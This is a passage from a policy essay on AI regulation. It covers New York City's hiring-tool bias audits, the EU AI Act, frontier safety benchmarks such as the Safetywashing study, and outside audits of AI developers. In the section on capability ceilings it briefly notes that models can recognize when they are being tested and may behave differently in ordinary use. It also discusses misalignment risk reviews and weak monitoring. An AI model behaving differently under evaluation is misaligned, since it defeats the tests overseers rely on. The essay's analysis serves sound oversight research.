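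An employer can also meet the threshold without making its tool fairer. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.76. If the employer lowers the cutoff so that 90 men and 78 women advance, the ratio rises to 0.87. The tool still ranks everyone as before, and 12 fewer women than men still advance. Women were 1.24 times as likely as men to be rejected and are now 2.2 times as likely. The lower cutoff does benefit the additional applicants who advance, unless a recruiter then rejects them by hand. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law does not make clear whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

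Choosing the data is an easier way to get a fair-looking result. An auditor normally has to use records of real applicants, but may use test data if there are too few records, and the city sets no requirements for that data. About 16 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data. In some of them the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, and in others every group had the same selection rate. Such results are bound to look fair, so they can't be used to judge the tool.

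Even audits of real applicants often leave out many people, because job seekers do not have to state their race or sex. In the city's own example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black men, the ratio for Black men could range from 0.38, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.39, if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

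The target gives firms almost no incentive to make hiring tools more capable, because the audit does not measure whether a tool picks good employees. A lottery that advanced half the applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. A developer might improve the ratio by correcting a real mistake, such as marking down applicants for an employment gap that has no bearing on the job, and the tool would then be both fairer and better. But the developer would gain no more under the law than by lowering the cutoff. For most firms, pursuing the ratio probably makes the tool compliant but no better, and firms that reclassify the tool or hide the audit do not change it at all.

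The federal basis for the target may soon disappear. The EEOC plans to rescind parts of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, and in its published agenda it projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to Ogletree, an employment law firm. The agency has also proposed ending the workforce reports that supply Local Law 144's racial and ethnic categories. Littler, another employment law firm, notes that people can still sue under federal and state law over practices with a discriminatory effect, so employers would still have a reason to avoid low ratios even without an official threshold.

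### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit or assessing asylum claims, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. Robustness means a system keeps working properly despite faults, errors or unexpected inputs. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use.

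Under Article 9, providers must test each system against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its purpose. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

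None of these articles contains a number, and the choice of metric can matter as much as the level required. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are qualified. A tool that rejects everyone is right about 950 people, so it is 95 percent accurate, but it is useless because it finds none of the qualified applicants. A provider free to choose any metric could truthfully declare 95 percent accuracy.

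The Act relies on technical standards to make its duties more precise, and the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but if they follow one that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that they meet the legal duties it covers. A company that uses another method has to show that the method is good enough. Any figure in an accepted standard would therefore become an attractive target, even though following the standard is voluntary. No single figure could suit both a tumor detector and a résumé screener, so a general standard is more likely to describe how to choose, test and report a metric. Such a standard would be closer to a duty to manage risk than to a performance standard.

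The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the duties. Systems on the list of high-risk purposes now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. Nobody yet knows from experience how the accuracy duty affects products.

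### Limits on use and duties of performance

The parts of the Act that forbid a use did not need technical standards, and most have applied since February 2025.

| Rule in the AI Act | Would it stop a system that made no mistakes? |
|---|---|
| Ban on reading emotions from faces or voices at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes |
| Ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV | Yes |
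| Limits on live facial recognition by police | Yes, outside the permitted purposes |
| Appropriate accuracy and robustness | No |
| Representative data and checks for bias | No, unless the provider had broken the data rules to build it |
| Human oversight and record-keeping | No, but people could monitor it and override it |

Hiring shows the difference between the two kinds of rule. An employer in the EU may not use software that infers candidates' emotions from their faces, however accurate it is, because the Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. New York City's Local Law 144 would allow the same software after a bias audit, whatever the result. EU employers may still use software that ranks candidates by their résumés, as long as the employer and the software's provider meet the duties for high-risk systems.

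The Act also gives companies less room than New York does to decide that they are out of scope. A provider can claim that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow preparatory task, but the provider must document its reasons. It cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people, which in EU law includes automatically evaluating their performance at work. Scoring job applicants with a tool would normally count as profiling, even if the score was only one of several criteria.

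The AI Act does not yet set a common numerical target, but its accuracy duty encourages companies to build more capable systems. Accuracy and robustness make almost any system more useful, whereas a better impact ratio in a bias audit need not. Encouraging accuracy suits a tool that screens for tumors better than a system that helps police identify people, because the harm from using the police system grows with its accuracy. The Act addresses part of that harm by separately limiting how such systems can be used. Where those limits do not apply, a company can satisfy the duty by building a more capable system, or by choosing a flattering metric and leaving the system unchanged.

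### Do audits make products look legitimate?

Critics of mandatory audits worry about who pays for them. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, distinguish auditors under contract to the company they examine from outsiders with no such tie. Companies often choose and pay the contracted auditors, who usually aim to limit the company's liability and check compliance. New York's law forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but it lets either one choose and pay the auditor. In the EU, providers of most systems on the high-risk list will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

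A study of pollution audits suggests that who pays auditors affects how truthfully they report. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

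Some evidence suggests that firms use hiring audits to reassure people. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version did not state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared tools had "passed" when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any measure. When the law took effect, some news outlets told readers that employers now had to prove their software was free of bias. This fits the third premise, that people treat a good result as an answer to the objection, although in this case the result did not have to be good. It is harder to say whether buyers or job seekers believed these claims. Most of the Cornell students, who had training and were looking for the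 audits, could not find them.

Another criticism is that removing bias from a system turns a political question into a technical one. Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses made this argument about EU policy in *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report for the campaign group European Digital Rights. If lawmakers define the problem as biased data or outputs, the companies that build the systems become best placed to solve it. One of the city's own examples is a tool that judges applicants' "culture fit". Applicants might have wanted to ask whether software should judge this at all, but the audit measures only whether the tool judges each group to be a good fit equally often.

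Audits can also miss discrimination that reaches the authorities. In the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, the software automatically rejected older applicants. Local Law 144 requires figures on race and sex but not on age or disability, so the same software could have had excellent impact ratios. Some auditors check more than the law requires, but a client that only wants to comply can hire a cheaper one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, describes a set of criteria for New York's audits that adds checks on how a company governs its tool and assesses the risks.

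The best argument for these audits is that published figures expose problems that would otherwise stay hidden. The companies that *Gender Shades* named reduced their gaps within months. Local Law 144 has had no such success, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under it when they wrote. But of the sets of results that contained a ratio below 0.8, 41 percent showed a tool favoring white applicants over another group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. Applicants and investigators can use such figures to decide where to look, although the figures don't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer can defend a difference by showing that the tool measures something the job requires. Hardly any employer published these figures before 2023. Dropping the audits because they leave out age, or the question of whether to use the tool at all, would mean losing that information.

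Numerical rules can also be easier to enforce, as their supporters argue. The Comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential problems because the city's rules specify what an audit must contain. They would have struggled to do so under a law that only told employers to use fair software. Inspectors face a similar difficulty in judging whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate" under the AI Act, at least until there are standards to point to. But even a precise formula still has to be enforced. The city's rules require auditors to divide by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, yet 54 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained one that did.

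The demand for numbers can also go too far. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring every AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. A regulator would approve a system only if its lowest score reached a set threshold. This rule would be quick to apply, but the proposal defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, so as written, a safe system could be rejected because its risk score is low. Reversing the scale would fix that error, but officials would still have to decide, for example, how much discrimination equals a score of 70.

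## Safety tests for frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test them for safety before release. If a law requires a certain result, its effect depends on whether high or low scores count as good. Some tests require a minimum score, such as the share of questions a model answers truthfully or the share of misuse attempts it resists, so developers try to raise the score. Others set a maximum score for a dangerous skill, such as hacking, so developers are content with a low one.

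A floor, or minimum required score, can reward capability, because a stronger model may score better without any extra work on safety. A ceiling, or maximum allowed score, avoids this problem but rewards weak testing, because a model with a dangerous skill can score as low on a careless test as a model that lacks the skill. Exhaust limits were also ceilings, and carmakers had no reason to look for driving conditions in which their cars emitted more.

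### The Safetywashing study

Safetywashing means presenting a capability improvement as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how easily the safety benchmarks of the time allowed this.

The researchers started with 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models, so they used it as each model's capability score. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with higher safety scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation,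 and −1 means the reverse order.

| What the test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards | HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
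| Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so by this measure the first three safety tests were hard to distinguish from capability tests. The researchers concluded that this was true of around half the safety benchmarks they studied. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model on more data, so a legal minimum score would reward it for something it was going to do anyway. On the tests with negative correlations, more capable models tended to score worse, because they flattered users more or knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

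The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A model that is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 99 percent confident but is right only 90 percent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of about 0.10, because the formula rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of over 0.95 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

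Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had used a test in this misleading way. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes some comparison questions whose answers are stated in the text. Results on those questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but the company reported them as a safety metric.

### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, and newer research confirms only part of the result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to each other. But more capable models did much worse on privacy and unsafe behavior.

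A bias test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question from the bias test BBQ, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Ren and colleagues had earlier found that most bias tests were fairly independent of capability. The two studies partly disagree, perhaps because they used different parts of BBQ.

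Refusal was the clearest exception to the link with capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A rule that set only a minimum refusal rate would therefore reward a developer for making its model less useful, much as a limit on gaps between groups can reward leveling down.

Other studies suggest that a model's capability is a poor guide to how safely it behaves. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences in scores: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends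 on context. If capability alone determined safety scores, one factor would probably have been enough.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models working as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary retail tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, to about 40, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. These correlations are too unstable to support a firm rule in either direction. Testing only a few models can easily mislead researchers. In this study, an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks was strong among seven models (−0.64) and absent among 18 (0.02).

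Some agent benchmarks also give good scores to programs that lack the skill being tested. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all the unsafe records, and 52.7 percent of its warnings are correct. Its F1 is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

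AgentHarm, another of these benchmarks, gives agents harmful tasks and scores them by how little they complete. A model that attempts a fraud and fails counts as safe, so a less capable model can score better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models tested and was also among the weakest on expert-level science questions. It may have refused the tasks, failed at them, or both.

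A good score may come from filters rather than from the model itself. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores only because filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. Such filters protect the public while they work, but the perfect scores don't show how the models would behave if a prompt got through.

### When more capability means more safety

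A safety score can be valuable even if it rises with capability. A more reliable model gives dangerous medical advice less often and writes fewer bugs into software that people depend on. If a chatbot answers a million medical questions a day and its rate of dangerous errors falls from 1 percent to half a percent, it gives 5,000 fewer dangerous answers a day. Users are safer whether the developer hired safety researchers or trained a bigger model. Performance standards are well suited to reducing this kind of harm, which comes from a model's errors.

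Correlations between models also cannot show what caused a score. Newer models have usually had both more training in general skills and more safety training, so either could explain their better scores. The correlations depend on which models are tested, so if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for weapons knowledge would weaken or even reverse.

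Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but point out that such systems could do more harm if someone misuses them. They mainly advise putting less specialized research into problems that shrink as models improve than into problems that persist or grow. A regulator might still want a minimum standard for truthfulness to stop companies from selling unreliable products, but meeting it would not address worries about weapons.

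### Ceilings on dangerous skills

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the capability that lets a model tutor chemistry students can also help someone do harm. A limit on dangerous skills is meant to prevent such misuse, but the test result depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks when experts give it good tools and several attempts, but only 35 with basic tools and a single attempt. If the limit is 50, the same model fails the thorough test and passes the light one. As the article in Issues in Science and Technology notes, models can also recognize that they are being tested, so a developer cannot assume that they will behave the same way in ordinary use.

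When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A minimum requirement for general capability would have penalized this change, while a limit on hacking skill would have rewarded it.

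But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 percent. The new model's score rose by 48 points, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. The removal therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was left out. A regulator who looked only at the effect of the removal would see a safety improvement, even though the new model is much better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in November. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train the model further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

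A computing threshold places extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of calculation to train a model. Careless testing cannot lower the amount a developer has used. A common estimate of that amount is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model trains on. A model with 1 trillion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceed the threshold.

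Computing power is only a proxy for danger. In the 2024 study, its correlation with capability was almost 0.97 for models before chat training. But a developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build a stronger model without crossing a computing threshold. The threshold can therefore give developers an incentive to get more capability out of each operation. This added incentive is probably weak, because complying with the rules above the threshold costs little compared with training such a model, and developers already want to save on computing.

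### What the frontier AI laws require

California and New York have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, and the EU has a voluntary code. None of them sets a safety score that a model must reach.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ |
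| Main duty | Publish a risk framework and follow it | Publish a risk framework and follow it | Write a risk framework, follow it and report to the EU's AI Office |
| Who sets the risk thresholds? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Required safety score | None | None | None |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what they do when a model crosses one, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect model weights from theft. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside assessors were involved.

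The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses much of the same wording. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

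The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act, which are separate from the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and to decide in advance which risks they will accept. To guard against weak testing, the code requires evaluators to use up-to-date methods to bring out a model's abilities and to match the effort a realistic attacker could manage.

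Safety testing rules for frontier models are duties to manage risk. They give developers little reason to make models more capable, because no score earns a license or a contract. A developer can usually release a model that crosses a capability threshold in its framework if it first adds safeguards.

The weakness of these laws is that developers write the limits they must obey. New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company with only $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Under *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside organizations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, which would make vague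 promises riskier.

Both state laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could restrain the behavior in the third premise, in which a company presents a good result as an answer to every objection. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company can mislead people with a true score by leaving out what the test does not cover.

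### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued in a risk report that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an independent evaluation group, examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

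METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The favorable conclusion therefore depends on the model being too weak to do much damage, and each new model could invalidate it. If the conclusion depended instead on the model having been trained to behave well, it might also hold for a more capable successor with the same training. Anthropic could truthfully report that an outside group agreed the risk was low, but a reader who heard only that wouldn't know that METR agreed because of the model's limited capabilities.

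The review also shows what an outsider can learn from confidential material. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### A proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors this kind of access routinely. Auditors would check whether a company's statements about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. METR staff were among the proposal's many authors, so METR's review is an example of the approach rather than independent support for it.

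The proposal defines four assurance levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine risk across the whole company. The proposal recommends level 2 soon for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

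Several parts of the proposal guard against the problem that Goodhart described. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers, and would protect the criteria against gaming. They would check that each test measures what it is supposed to and resembles real use. They would also examine staff decisions, computer security and models that the company uses only internally, so a company could not pass just by preparing one model well. Audit findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held. Under such a rule, METR's conclusion would lapse once Anthropic had a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

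These measures make a score harder to exploit, but they leave more to the auditors' judgment, and a company may look for lenient auditors. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and would prevent companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. It also recommends a public-interest body to oversee auditors, modeled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It does not specify who should pay the auditors, although the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests that how they are paid is important.

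Companies could also make the assurance levels a target. A higher level means more confidence in the auditors' findings, which may be bad. A company could still advertise a level 2 audit as if it were a safety grade, much as some vendors advertise a bias audit without showing the results.

### How a weak safety rule can make products less safe

A weak safety rule can also backfire by letting one firm leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and decides how much to invest in its safety and performance. A specialist then adapts the model for a field such as medicine and can add more of both. The firms share the revenue, which rises with the final product's safety and performance. A regulator can set a safety minimum for the generalist's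 model, the final product, or both.

As a simple example that leaves out performance, suppose each firm earns 1 for every point of safety in the final product, and adding x points costs a firm x² ÷ 20. Without a rule, each firm adds 10 points, because each further point would cost more than it earns.

| Minimum safety | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
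|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 16 for the final product | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 12 for the general model | 12 | 10 | 22 | 14.8 | 17 |
| 20 for the general model, 40 for the final product | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, the generalist knows that the specialist must reach 16 whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety, saving 5 in costs and losing only 4 in revenue. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum, so the product is less safe than it would have been without a rule. Any minimum between 15 and 20 for the final product has this effect. Below 15, the generalist does better by investing as before. Above 20, the rule makes the product safer, unless it is so strict that the specialist gives up.

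The last row shows the opposite result. Without a rule, each firm invests too little because the other firm gets half the benefit. When a rule makes both invest more, safety doubles and both make more money. Either firm might support such a rule, even though it would not have invested that much on its own.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a minimum safety standard can backfire whenever costs rise with the square of investment, as they do here, and the firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. It backfires only when the minimum is no higher than the safety level the firms would have reached anyway, and never when it applies to the generalist alone. California's and New York's laws target the developers of general models, so they carry less of this risk than a law that puts its duties mainly on the firms that adapt models for particular uses.

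The result depends on the strong assumptions that safety is a single number everyone can observe, the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly, and buyers pay more for safer products. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety the generalist leaves out, which may be unrealistic if only the original developer can remove a dangerous skill. A hospital software company that could not repair an unsafe general model would have to buy another one, and the threat of losing such customers would give the generalist a reason to keep investing in safety. Finally, the result assumes that the specialist never makes the product less safe, but adapting a real AI model can weaken its safeguards.

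## How to write rules that do not reward capability

A rule rewards capability when a better score earns a firm something it wants, such as a license or a larger market. Legislators may want to keep this reward for a program that detects tumors, because it is useful there. For a product whose use is part of the harm, they can weaken the reward by separating permission from the score, or by making it harder to raise the score without reducing the harm. They cannot make the fourth premise false through drafting, because people will still object to things that no test measures, but they can write separate rules for those objections.

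### Decide on the use first

The simplest remedy is to decide whether to allow a use before anyone tests its accuracy, and not to let the results change that decision. This blocks the third premise in law, because officials cannot treat a pass as an answer to other objections. The EU's ban on reading workers' emotions from their faces works this way. By contrast, good results for the five leading systems would have helped to lift the restrictions in Washington's failed 2019–20 bill.

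A ban also prevents whatever good the forbidden use would have done, such as finding missing teenagers. People can get around bans, and governments can relax them under pressure. San Francisco officers asked police elsewhere to run searches for them, and New Orleans relaxed its ban after killings rose.

A ban or licensing rule also needs a workable definition of what it covers. In 2011 Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars, but its definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a narrower definition, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how rules for new technology go wrong. A carelessly worded ban on face recognition could similarly cover the software that unlocks an officer's phone. Defining the banned use by its purpose, such as identifying passers-by in public places,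 would avoid this.

### Cap the amount of use

A cap on use stops a firm or a police force from using a system more widely because it has become more accurate. The premises of the argument still hold, but the second half of the conclusion, that the rule rewards what it was meant to limit, no longer follows.

If a law caps the harm from an activity rather than the activity itself, better technology allows more of the activity. Suppose police scan 1,000,000 faces a year with 1 false alert per 1,000 scans, then buy software with a tenth of that error rate. If the law caps scans at 1,000,000 a year, false alerts fall from 1,000 to 100. If it caps false alerts at 1,000, the police can scan 10,000,000 faces. The US Congress capped harm in 1990 when it limited power plants' total sulfur dioxide emissions. A company with cleaner plants could burn more coal, which was reasonable because Congress wanted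 to reduce pollution, not coal use.

The EU's AI Act comes close to capping use, since it requires police to limit each live search by time, place and the people they are looking for. But it sets no annual total, and neither does Britain's plan for a new law on police facial recognition.

Police could get around a cap on scans by lengthening the watchlist. Scanning 1,000,000 faces against 1,800 photographs takes 1.8 billion comparisons, and against 18,000 photographs it takes 18 billion, so the law should cap both the number of scans and the length of the watchlist. But a force that had used up its scans by November would need an emergency exception to scan for a kidnapped child in December, and police might then start to use that exception routinely.

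### Measure harm in operation

Measuring harm in ordinary use prevents a firm from improving only its score, which is one part of the second premise. A laboratory test may not even cover the product on sale. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) lets vendors submit algorithms that they do not sell. Paravision's *Key Considerations for Choosing a Face Recognition Partner* (2022), a vendor's guide for buyers, says that some companies do this and that tenders often require top NIST results, though Paravision has an interest in raising doubts about its rivals. A law that relies on such tests could prevent the problem by requiring testers to get their copy of the software from a customer.

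Fuel meters in cars are one working example of measuring a product in ordinary use, but this kind of measurement is less developed for AI. A March 2026 NIST report, cited in Issues in Science and Technology, found that developers and regulators put far more effort into testing systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards.

Monitoring can fail if the people with something to hide control the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou devised a check for this that compares the days when local governments' air monitors are off with the days when the same governments warned the public to expect bad air. If monitors go off unusually often on the warning days, someone may be turning them off on purpose.

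Some errors are also hard to count outside the laboratory. Police can count false alerts, but they cannot count missed matches unless a tester sends volunteers past the cameras. To calculate error rates by race, someone has to record or estimate the race of passers-by, which is itself intrusive. Monitoring finds harm only after it has begun, so a dangerous product still needs a test before release.

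### Unannounced tests and independent testers

Firms find it harder to prepare for a test if they do not know when it will happen or what will be in it. If a tester draws 500 cases at random from a pool of 50,000 each time, a vendor that has memorized the last test will recognize only about five cases in the next one.

When a monitoring schedule is public, polluters can limit their cuts to the days they are checked. Many American air monitoring stations run only once every three, six or twelve days, on dates that the EPA has published on its website. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from areas with a six-day schedule and found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Polluters cut back briefly on monitored days, especially when the city was at risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local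 governments helped to coordinate the cuts.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on average on days when stations that sample every third day were off. Among the stations where air was worse on off days, 18 percent would have shown their area exceeding the limit instead of meeting it if the readings had reflected those days. The inspectors did not find deliberate evasion at any particular station. They advised the EPA to share the sampling schedule only with the agencies and laboratories that need it and to check readings against other data, and the EPA agreed.

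A surprise inspection does not help much if the firm pays the inspector. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59 percent actually did, according to Duflo and colleagues. This happened even though the state already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

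*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which auditors at about half of 473 factories were assigned at random and paid centrally. Independent engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

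The new audits cost 45,000 rupees on average, compared with about 24,000 on the open market. Much of the difference went toward the readings that auditors were supposed to take, which the market price was too low to cover. A levy on the regulated firms could pay for such a system, as long as the firms had no say in which auditor they got.

Secret tests also have a drawback, because firms cannot challenge mistakes they cannot see. The US Federal Reserve uses models of a severe recession to decide how much capital large banks must hold. Banking groups sued in 2024, claiming that keeping the models secret broke the law on how federal agencies act, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to propose publishing the models every year, according to the ABA Banking Journal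 (2025), whose publisher was one of the groups that sued. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that critics fear banks will use the models to game the test. The proposal was still open for comment in February 2026 (Hintze, 2026).

A regulator can avoid most of this conflict by publishing its methods and past test cases while keeping the next cases and dates secret. NIST similarly explains how it tests face recognition but does not release the photographs.

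### Use safety measures that do not rise with capability

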